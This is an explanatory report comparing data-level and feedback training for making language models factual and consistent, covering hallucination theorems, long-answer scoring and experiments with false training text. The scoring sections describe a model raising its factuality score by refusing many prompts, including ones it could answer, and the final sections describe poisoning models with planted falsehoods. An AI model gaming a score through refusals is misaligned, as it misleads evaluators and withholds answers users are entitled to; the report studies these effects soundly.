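# Training data versus later feedback as ways to make language models factual and consistent

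## What do factuality and consistency mean, and where in training can they be instilled?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The text is usually fluent, but some of it is false, and two answers from the same model can contradict each other. Developers have two broad ways to reduce these faults through training. They can change the text that the model learns to imitate, or they can score candidate answers, usually the model's own, and train the model towards the better ones.

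### Factuality, faithfulness and consistency

Factuality is agreement between a model's claims and the world. Faithfulness is agreement with a document that the user supplies, such as an article to summarize. A claim can easily meet one standard and fail the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is factually right but unfaithful to the text. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines a faithfulness error as any departure from the source, true or not, and a factuality error as any false claim, whatever the source contains.

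"Hallucination" most often means a plausible but false statement produced by a model. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, uses the word more narrowly, for output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the user's input. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it is not a hallucination in the narrow sense, because it agrees with the training data. The narrow definition is useful because a model can learn to hallucinate less, by declining unfamiliar questions, without learning any new facts. But it also excludes falsehoods that the model picked up from its training text, which are the errors that cleaner text should prevent, so the wider definition suits this report better.

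In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system truthful if its statements match the world and honest if they match its beliefs. They prefer truthfulness as a target, partly because it can be tested without a theory of what an AI system believes.

Consistency is agreement among a model's own answers. In the simplest form, a model gives the same answer when a prompt is reworded. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on"; a model that completes one with NBC and the other with ABC is inconsistent. A consistent model also doesn't affirm both a statement and its negation. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey, cites a Llama 2 model that answered "true" both when asked whether an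 albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. Consistency also applies to different claims linked by implication. All iron is metal, so a model that accepts that a material is iron must also accept that it is metal.

Models can also fail when a question is reversed. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The same models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the failure seems to come more from how training stores the fact than from an inability to draw the inference.

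A consistent model can still be wrong most of the time. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a type of question, and it was 100% consistent but only 23% accurate. BERT-large, a much smaller model than today's, was right 48% of the time, gave matching answers on 61% of pairs of rewordings, and was right under every wording for only 29.5% of the facts. Inconsistency is stronger evidence of error, because two contradictory answers cannot both be true. A contradiction reveals an error without anyone looking up the fact, though it doesn't show which answer is wrong.

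### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make each actual next token in a huge text corpus more probable. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The resulting base model has been trained to predict what people wrote, whether true or false. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers want a model to be aware of a misconception that half the population believes, but certainly do not want it to assert that misconception in half of its answers.

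Everything after pretraining is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on prompts paired with example responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes that the objective is still next-token prediction, and only the text has changed. The examples give the model a pattern to copy but no information about what is wrong with other answers.

Preference learning trains a model on comparisons between outputs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how this works in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators rank several outputs, and developers combine the rankings where annotators overlap. A separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then tunes the language model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. The usual statistical assumption is that an annotator prefers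 answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its state after supervised fine-tuning.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments where the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order.

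Either way, training favors true outputs only to the extent that annotators check for truth. Coyne distinguishes annotators who supply evidence about a fact from annotators who exercise authority over how a system should behave. Asking annotators whether an output is true, given what they know, invites them to supply evidence, while asking which output they prefer invites them to exercise authority. A developer who wants factuality but asks about preference may therefore get something else, and how RLHF affects accuracy in practice has to be tested by experiment. Where a rule can settle correctness, as with the final answer to a sum, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

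*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents how the Allen Institute for AI and its partners trained an open 32-billion-parameter model. They pretrained it on 5.5 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" it on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen maths, code and question answering, and then used another 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text it can handle. SFT, DPO and training with verifiable rewards came last. Base training took 47 of the roughly 56 days, and post-training took the other nine.

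### Why a trained constraint is only a shift in probabilities

A database can enforce a rule, such as one social security number per person, by rejecting any entry that breaks it. Mousavi and Termehchy (2023), in *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, point out that real databases often contain records that violate their constraints, but maintainers can find and repair them. A language model has no records to repair, and Mousavi and Termehchy describe it as an approximate model of factual information, in which facts and linguistic patterns mix in a form that people cannot readily interpret. Nobody can simply enter "every employee is a person" into the model, and training can only make violations of such a rule less likely.

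For RLHF, Rafailov and colleagues give the exact form of the ideal solution. For a prompt and a possible answer y:

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(reward of y ÷ β) ÷ Z

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty on drift, and Z rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model gives a true answer 60% of the time and a false one 40% of the time, the true answer earns a reward of 1 and the false one 0, and β is 0.5. The true answer's weight grows by a factor of about 7.4, and the false answer's probability falls from 40% to roughly 8%. With β at 0.1, it falls to about 0.003%, though no finite reward brings it to zero.

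The formula also implies that, with β at 0.5, an answer the earlier model gave once in a million tries would appear about seven times in a million. Feedback of this kind therefore mostly selects among answers that earlier training already made likely. Real training only approximates the formula, and its effect on questions unlike those in the feedback data depends on how well the model generalises.

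Even a small remaining chance of error per claim matters in a long answer. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the rest, an answer with 40 claims has a 55% chance of containing at least one false claim. Developers can apply hard filters as the model writes, but Mousavi and Termehchy argue that these catch only a limited set of inconsistencies and often make the text less coherent.

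### Data-level and feedback methods

A data-level method changes the text that a model learns to imitate. Evans and colleagues described this idea early on in *Truthful AI*. They proposed writing and selecting training texts for accuracy (more textbooks and academic papers, less unreliable content) and adding both texts annotated for truthfulness and material that helps ground claims, such as maps, sensor readings and database entries. They also proposed reinforcement learning from careful human judgements of truth, which is a feedback method, and suggested that developers could combine the two approaches.

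A feedback method scores or ranks candidate outputs and trains the model towards the better ones. Both data-level and feedback methods can be used in either pretraining or post-training. SFT, for example, is part of post-training but works purely by imitation, so editing its examples is a data-level method. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) remove from the example responses any claim that the base model cannot reliably recall. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes pretraining that uses feedback. As documents stream in, a strong existing model judges possible continuations for quality, safety and factuality, and reinforcement learning uses those judgements as rewards to train the new model.

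| | Data-level methods | Feedback methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | Filtering, rewriting or labelling the corpus | Rewards for continuations of documents |
| Post-training | SFT on selected or edited responses | RLHF, DPO, verifiable rewards |

Some methods are close to the boundary between data-level and feedback methods. In one, which Becker and colleagues call Evidence Rewrite, the base model drafts an answer, a fact-checking program tests each claim, and another model rewrites the draft using only the supported claims. SFT then trains the base model on the rewritten answers. Although the method scores the model's own output, it counts as data-level because the model only learns to imitate the rewritten answers, and the discarded claims play no part in the training signal.

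Imitation and feedback are worth separating because they give the model different training signals. Imitation raises the probability of the text provided, and the probability of other text falls only because probabilities must sum to one. It never singles out a mistake that the model is prone to make, whereas feedback can if the scorer notices the mistake. Theorists have also proved limits on what even an error-free corpus can achieve.

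### How researchers score long answers

Short answers are easy to mark, but a biography is harder because it mixes true and false statements, often within one sentence. The standard approach comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which asked models for biographies, split each answer into atomic claims (short statements with one piece of information each), and had annotators check every claim against Wikipedia. In the automated version, a program retrieves relevant passages and a language model classifies each claim as supported or unsupported by them. An answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that are supported, and a model's FActScore is its average precision over the prompts it answers. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%.

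The score rests on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, retains: whether the reference source supports a claim is never in dispute, all claims count equally, and the source does not contradict itself. A wrong birthplace therefore lowers the score no more than a wrong minor award. A correct claim also counts against the model if Wikipedia omits it, because the score measures support rather than truth. Min and colleagues' best automatic checkers came within two percentage points of the human score for each model they tested. However, wrongly accepted claims can offset wrongly rejected ones in an average, and Min and colleagues warn that individual verdicts are less reliable.

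Precision also doesn't measure coverage, which is how many correct and relevant claims an answer contains. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that scores well on precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Refusals are the extreme case of low coverage. The original formula leaves them out, while Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported.

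Suppose a tester asks a model for ten biographies, five of famous people and five of obscure ones, and each answer contains ten claims. The model gets nine claims right for each famous person and three for each obscure one. Now suppose the same model, with no new knowledge, refuses four of the prompts.

| | Answers all ten | Refuses four obscure people | Refuses four famous people |
|---|---|---|---|
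| Supported claims | 60 | 48 | 24 |
| Unsupported claims | 40 | 12 | 36 |
| Score, refusals left out | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Score, refusals counted as fully correct | 60% | 88% | 64% |

Declining a prompt never lowers the score if refusals count as correct, but if refusals are left out, it raises the score only when the answer would have scored below the model's average. Under the first rule, the model in the last column gains four points even though it refuses the questions it handles best and provides less than half as many supported claims as before. If it refused everything, it would score 100% under that rule, and under the other there would be no answers to average. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims beside the score.

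The same effect appears in real results. Becker and colleagues requested 500 biographies from two versions of a small Qwen model. After ordinary SFT, the model refused four requests and scored 34.1%, with refusals counted as correct. After SFT on examples that left out the claims it could not recall, it refused 252 and scored 76.4%, of which refusals contributed 50.4 points. Among the claims in actual answers, the supported share rose by 20 points, from 36.0% to 56.2%, compared with a 42-point rise in the overall score. The number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. The 20-point gain is itself partly due to selection, because the refusals were almost all for people about whom the ordinary model had written falsehoods.

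## Would a corpus free of false statements yield a model that makes none?

In general it would not, unless the model did little more than repeat its corpus or decline to answer. A useful model writes sentences that its corpus doesn't contain, and some of these can be false even if everything in the corpus is true. Theorists proved four results along these lines in 2024 and 2025, all assuming an error-free corpus. The results' other assumptions differ, and theorists' further conclusion that models need feedback as well as good text depends heavily on those assumptions.

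### Facts that appear only once

The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) covers only arbitrary facts, which no rule connects to other facts. The paper's example is whether a person named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday, which nobody can work out without having read about it. Most birthdays are also arbitrary. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic instead, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

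It also concerns only models that are close to calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to whole pieces of information. If a model is calibrated, all the claims it produces with some probability z also have an average probability of z in the kind of text that the corpus came from. This requirement is modest, because a model can meet it by giving every plausible claim the same probability, even with no information about which claims are true.

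A statistical rule that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing, can be used to estimate how often a calibrated model will write about something absent from its corpus. The rule is that the chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 posts about lunches, and 500 of them describe a lunch that no other post mentions. About half of any further posts would then describe lunches that the corpus lacks. A calibrated model has to reproduce this pattern, so about half of its posts will describe lunches that it never read about. It can't distinguish the real ones from the far larger number of plausible lunches that never happened, so nearly all of these posts will be false.

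In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds for at least 99% of training sets:

rate of false claims ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration is the model's distance from calibration on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms are tiny if the corpus is large and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.

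The proof assumes an unchanging world, documents sampled independently with at most one fact in each, and a model that writes without a prompt. Its most important assumption is that, given the corpus, all unseen claims are equally likely to be true. This fails if, for example, someone eats the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit and infer lunches the corpus doesn't mention. Kalai and Vempala also prove a weaker bound for cases where some unseen claims are more likely than others.

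The theorem doesn't explain errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, on publishers' pages, CVs and indexes, so the invented references that language models became notorious for must have some other cause, such as limited capacity. The theorem also doesn't explain unfaithful summaries, because a program could in principle check each summary against the document and discard the bad ones.

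### Recognising errors and avoiding them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to errors of every kind, and to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". They compare writing with a task that they call Is-It-Valid: given a plausible string of text, decide whether it is valid or an error. Half of the test strings come from the same error-free source as the training data, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can do this task if one accepts the strings to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and rejects the rest, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's two error rates then obey

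err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test strings that it misclassifies.
- |V| is the number of valid strings.
- δ is a simple measure of miscalibration: the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted strings and their total probability in the training source.

Half of the test strings are valid and half are errors, so 2·err_iiv equals the share of valid text that the classifier rejects plus the share of possible errors that it accepts. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so if the classifier accepts a tenth of all errors, the model writes those errors more than a tenth of the time. The rejected valid text has a probability in the training source that is at most δ more than the probability the model gives to all rejected strings together. Some of those rejected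 strings are errors, and the model's probability of writing them is part of err. The rest are valid, and since there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, they add at most |V|/|E|. In total, 2·err_iiv is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, and rearranging gives the bound.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid answers to errors, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthday appears there only once, then by Good's rule about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthday the corpus never gives. The classifier can do no better than chance on these people, so its error rate, err_iiv, is about 10%. Doubling that gives an error rate of about 20% for the language model.

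The full theorem subtracts another term for chance. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learning algorithm whose error rate in this example would be at most about 20.1%, so no proof could raise the minimum much. These percentages are shares of questions, weighted by how often each comes up, not shares of people. Einstein's birthday comes up often, and large models seldom get it wrong.

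The bound would mean little if δ were usually large, but standard pretraining tends to make it small. If δ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted strings by some common factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would lower the pretraining loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. Any network flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which is consistent with this argument.

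Misclassification can also happen because a model is too simple, not just because it lacks facts. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot correctly finish both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the two prompts are equally common, it makes an error at least half the time, however clean its corpus, and only a better model helps. In a modern parallel from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, counts letters reliably.

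Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion that all language models must hallucinate. A system could look up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, pass sums to a calculator, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never err, but it would be badly calibrated, with a large δ. They argue that errors persist after post-training largely because tests reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, keeps both parts of the argument.

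### A choice between two models

Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) do not rely on calibration in *No Free Lunch*. They first restrict the learner, meaning any procedure that turns a training set into a model, to a fixed list of models. A developer who has settled on one network architecture has restricted the learner in this way, though the list is very long.

A learner trained only on true statements can still choose a model that writes only false ones, even when it has just two models to choose from. Suppose every statement in the corpus is a truth about chemistry. One model writes only sentences that date a certain battle to 1410, and the other writes only sentences that date it to 1411. The corpus does not help the learner choose between them, so whatever rule the learner follows, it picks one of the models at least half the time, and that model could be the wrong one. Every sentence that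 model writes would then be false, even though the other model would have made no errors.

Wu and colleagues admit that this example is pathological, because the corpus has nothing in common with either model. Their main negative theorem avoids this problem. In its setup, each number between 0 and 1 stands for a statement. Model 1 picks evenly from the lower half of the numbers and model 2 from the upper half. In one possible world, every statement in the lower half is true, but only finitely many in the upper half are. In the other world, the halves are swapped. In both worlds, half of the corpus comes from each range, so the learner could only tell which range has finitely many true statements by seeing repeats. If that range has far more than 2n² true statements, a corpus of n statements has at least a 75% chance of containing no repeats. The learner therefore picks the wrong model more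 than a third of the time in at least one of the worlds.

The theorem shows only that, for any given corpus size, there is a world so large that a corpus of that size is too small. In any one of these worlds, a large enough corpus would contain repeats and reveal the answer.

The positive result in the same work has received less attention. Suppose that the learner may output any model and knows a collection of possible sets of facts that includes the true one. The collection's VC dimension, a measure of its complexity, is the size of the largest group of statements for which the collection allows every combination of true and false. If this number is finite, true statements alone are enough to push the error rate below any chosen level ε, and the necessary corpus grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension divided by ε. The learner keeps every set of facts that fits the corpus, then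 selects the most informative model that would rarely err under any of them. The source of the corpus very probably also meets this condition, so the selected model is at least as informative as the source. The method requires no human labels, but it is not computationally efficient.

The positive result is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's bound, as the example of birthdays shows. If the collection allows any combination of birthdays for a million people, its VC dimension is one million, because the statements "this person was born on 1 January", one for each person, can be true or false in any combination. The corpus then has to grow with the number of people. Facts that follow a simple rule form a much less complex collection, and far fewer examples can determine them.

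A learner that has to choose a model from a fixed list can still fail even if it knows the collection of possible sets of facts. Suppose that there are two possible sets of 100 statements each, that they share only one statement, and that each available model picks evenly from one of the sets. If the corpus contains only the shared statement, repeated endlessly, the learner can't tell which set is correct, and the wrong choice gives an error rate of 99%. Wu and colleagues see post-training with human feedback as one practical way to supply knowledge about the set of facts. Their theorem requires that knowledge, whatever its source.

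### Detecting falsehoods from true examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program, the detector, could learn to catch a model's falsehoods. They adapt a game that E. Mark Gold devised in the 1960s to study language learning. An adversary chooses one "language" from a list to be the truth, where each language is a set of statements. The adversary then shows the detector true statements one by one, in any order and with repeats allowed, so that every true statement eventually appears. The detector can also ask whether the model would produce a given statement. It succeeds if its verdict on the model is correct from some point onwards, even if nobody can tell when that point has come.

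In the example from Karbasi and colleagues, whole numbers stand for statements, and each possible truth consists of the multiples of some number n. Say that the adversary chooses the even numbers. A model that produces the multiples of 4 makes no false statements, whereas a model that produces the multiples of 3 does, starting with 3 itself. Detection is possible here, because the smallest number in the stream will eventually be 2, and that reveals the whole set. (Karbasi and colleagues write that no detector exists for this example, but their own general criterion implies that one does.)

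Every detector fails on a slightly different list. Suppose the true statements are either the numbers from 1 to k, for some unknown k, or all whole numbers, and the model produces every whole number. The adversary shows the number 1 repeatedly until the detector reports falsehoods. The detector must eventually do so, because 1 might be the only true statement. The adversary then shows 2 until the detector reports falsehoods again, then 3, and so on. Over time the stream includes every whole number, so the model has made no false statements, yet the detector reports falsehoods infinitely often.

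Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true examples is possible for exactly those lists on which a learner can identify the true language. A program that has identified the true language can compare the model's outputs with it. Conversely, suppose that a detector exists. The stream of true examples eventually rules out every candidate that lacks some true statement. The remaining wrong candidates contain every true statement plus some false ones, and the detector can expose them by testing each candidate as if it were a model. The first candidate on the list to pass both checks is the true language. Dana Angluin's 1980 results show that identification fails for most lists of interest, so detection fails for them too.

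Labelled falsehoods remove this difficulty. The adversary now shows every possible statement, each marked true or false, and the detector reports a problem as soon as it sees a statement marked false that the model would produce. If the model would produce any false statement, the stream will eventually include it. This works for every countable list, meaning any list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Karbasi and colleagues conclude that labelled falsehoods are necessary for detection, and they cite this as theoretical support for RLHF.

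That conclusion probably goes further than the theorem supports. The stream eventually labels every statement, and the detector never has to judge one that hasn't been labelled yet. Human raters label only a tiny fraction of what a model might write, so the outcome depends on how well the reward model generalises to the rest.

### Do these results make feedback necessary?

A model can avoid errors without feedback by abstaining when it is uncertain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out. Becker and colleagues produced a large shift towards refusal just by editing fine-tuning examples, without a reward signal. Because abstaining limits how much a model can answer, *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) recasts the problem as one of coverage, asking how large a class of questions a system that never errs can guarantee to answer correctly.

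Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions but drop calibration, and consider only how often a model writes something outside its corpus. Suppose there are at most a million facts and a billion unseen statements, and 10% of a model's output lies outside the corpus. Their bound implies that, with 95% probability, at least 9.8% of the output is false. Within this framework, only a model that never goes beyond its corpus is guaranteed to write nothing false. However, the framework assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which rules out inference. A model that has learned arithmetic, for example, can correctly write a sum it has not seen. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback could reduce errors while a model continues to write new things, but they offer this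 as an interpretation and prove nothing about it.

Producing true statements is also easier than detecting false ones. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the same kind of game but asks the learner to produce new true statements. It proves that a learner given only true examples can eventually do so without error for every countable list of infinite languages. For example, if the true numbers are the multiples of some unknown number, a learner that has seen 12 can safely produce 24, 36 and 48, because any multiple of a true number is also true. If the true numbers are all the even numbers, these outputs are correct but leave out most of them.

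Omissions are hard to avoid when a model learns only from true statements. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis and Mehrotra (2024) study generation with breadth, in which the learner must cover the language as well as avoid errors. They find that true examples are often not enough for both, but that adding labelled falsehoods makes both possible for every countable list of languages. This is the best theoretical argument for negative examples, because it concerns a model that is meant to be useful as well as correct. However, it is an argument for information about what is false, which a developer can put into a training corpus as labelled text without scoring the model's own answers.

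*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) tested the value of this information on multiple-choice questions. The study used a model that scores answers by a likelihood ratio, which let the researchers control how many wrong answers it learned from. Training on correct answers alone did little to reduce the probability of plausible wrong ones, while training on wrong answers made the model better at identifying them. During one critical phase of training, each wrong example also improved accuracy much more than a correct example did under ordinary fine-tuning. Near misses, which are plausible but wrong answers, had the most influence. Feedback has a practical advantage here because a model's own mistakes are a ready source of near misses, though people or programs can write them too.

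Theorems about the limit also don't indicate how many errors a model makes before reaching it, or how many labels it needs. Karbasi and colleagues leave the number of labels open. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies the errors by measuring the fraction of steps at which a learner produces something false. For any positive error rate, it constructs a collection of languages on which no learner can go below that rate, even if it sacrifices breadth. Such collections have to be uncountable, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result rules out this lower bound for countable ones, and it is not clear that they resemble anything a language model faces.

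Kalai and Vempala's bound is easier to test because it relates an error rate to something countable in the training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that simple corpus statistics can therefore estimate the error rate if the model is calibrated well enough. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) used 10,000 true statements about films to train very simple models, which predict each item from the one before. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This result is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

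Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models less calibrated by changing only the training data. They fine-tuned a small network, T5-small, on synthetic biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. False statements in free writing fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but the false statements persisted. Miao and Kearns think repetition concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well, so it less often produces statements it is unsure of. The benefit depends on the architecture. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition cut them by only 8–10%. Still, the T5 result shows that training data, without feedback, can move a model away from calibration in a helpful direction.

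Facts that are rare or missing from the corpus account for only some model errors. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote biographies that fit two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose between the two. Eight model configurations from four families had error rates of 2.5% to 37.2% on these 2,925 questions. In many cases the model had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it, since it answered correctly when asked about the facts separately.

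Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to frequent associations in the training text that outweigh a decisive detail. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to get there too. This is presumably because text about short distances usually mentions walking. None of that text needs to be false, so removing false statements from the corpus would leave the association intact.

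## What do filtering, rewriting and repetition of pretraining text do for factual accuracy?

Developers filter and rewrite pretraining text mainly to get clear, useful documents, and few of their tools check whether statements are true. Experiments show that models recall a fact much better when the training text states it in several different ways. The effect of removing false statements is far less certain, because hardly anyone has varied the accuracy of a pretraining corpus while keeping everything else about it the same.

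### How developers curate a corpus

A typical corpus starts with billions of web pages. Developers extract the text, discard spam and menus, and remove exact and near copies (deduplication). They then score each page with a quality classifier, a small model trained on examples of good and bad text, and keep the pages that score above a threshold. The examples determine what counts as quality. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used web corpus, a language model rated a sample of pages for educational value, and the classifier learned to predict those ratings. Developers also decide how much text to take from each source, and they often show a model trusted sources such as Wikipedia several times.

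None of these steps compares a claim with evidence, so a filter can keep a well-written page that repeats a medical myth and drop an accurate table that is poorly formatted. Filtering can still remove falsehoods indirectly if they cluster in the same documents. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) looks for such clusters in news articles in which annotators had labelled every event as true or false. Two events from the same article were both false about 0.09% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. This is only weak evidence that factual errors cluster, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. A correct report that a strike did not take place, for example, counts as false.

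More recently, developers have begun to rewrite text with a language model. WRAP restates passages in several styles, including questions and answers. Nemotron-CC uses five prompts that produce, for example, lists of facts and Wikipedia-style prose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AFCS* that both methods let the rewriting model choose which facts to keep, and that it tends to drop minor names, table rows and exact dates. Their method, AFCS, first extracts single facts from an article, checks each against the passage it came from, then generates several texts around each fact. The resulting text contained 85% of a sample of source facts, compared with 73% for WRAP and 77% for Nemotron-CC.

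Wang and colleagues applied all three methods to English Wikipedia and continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 20 billion tokens from each. They tested the models on SimpleQA, which contains short questions about obscure facts, and PopQA, which contains questions about subjects of varying popularity.

| Added training text | SimpleQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 23.1% |
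| WRAP | 4.0% | 25.7% |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.0% | 26.4% |
| AFCS | 5.6% | 29.8% |
| AFCS without the check against the source | 5.5% | 29.8% |

Leaving out the check barely changed the scores, but this doesn't show that false training text is harmless. In a hand-checked sample, 94% of the extracted facts were correct, so the check had few errors to remove. A false statement about one person may not affect the model's answers about another. And the check only tests agreement with Wikipedia, so it would miss any errors in Wikipedia itself.

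### Has anyone varied only the truth of the text?

To test directly whether false statements in pretraining text make a model less accurate, one could train two models from scratch on ordinary text with the same topics, style and frequencies, but with the false statements corrected in one version. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison at the scale of current models. The closest experiments either use small models and artificial text or start from a model that has already finished pretraining.

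Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on maths problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, so neither had an advantage in frequency or format. Krestnikov then compared the model's probability for the correct solution with its total probability for all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have written. A model that copied the frequencies in the corpus would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

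When the errors in the training text were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the time, though three smaller models showed no preference for it. When the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed one false rule, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution only 49% of the time. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave it about 55–57% of the time with random errors and 49–51% with a consistent false rule. Models of these sizes trained only on correct solutions gave them 96–99% of the time.

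Models trained by next-token prediction slightly favoured the truth over scattered errors, but usually not over a consistent falsehood. (In one exception, where the false rule changed only the first multiplication in each solution, the model favoured the correct version in 56% of comparisons.) When the false rule was consistent, the model's preference depended mostly on how often each version appeared in training. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model favoured the false version in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, it favoured the false version in 90%. Models trained on a mix of original Wikipedia paragraphs and copies with consistent substitutions, such as "Tokyo" for every "Paris", also showed no preference for the originals. Real corpora contain a much smaller share of errors, but the results suggest that a truth filter would help most with misconceptions that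 many pages repeat in the same form.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued training eight larger pretrained models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters. They used pairs of corpora that matched row by row, except that statements about certain capitals were true in one corpus and false in the other (e.g. "The capital of France is Berlin"). After 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital on 96–100% of direct questions.

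The effect on decisions was smaller. In one game, a fixed program used a model's yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cards. After false training, the program picked the false capital only 2–14 percentage points more often than after truthful training, but its accuracy was 3–26 points lower because it also picked other wrong cards more often. False training did little more harm to general knowledge than truthful training did. One model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell 4.4 points after false training and 0.3 points less after truthful training, a difference that could be due to chance.

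Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. When asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, the model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers. After training on corrected versions of the posts it did so in 3 of 36, and after training on neutral text in 1 of 36. Correcting the posts clearly made the model repeat the claim less often in open-ended writing. But the posts made up almost 2% of the training tokens, a far larger share than one story would have in a pretraining corpus.

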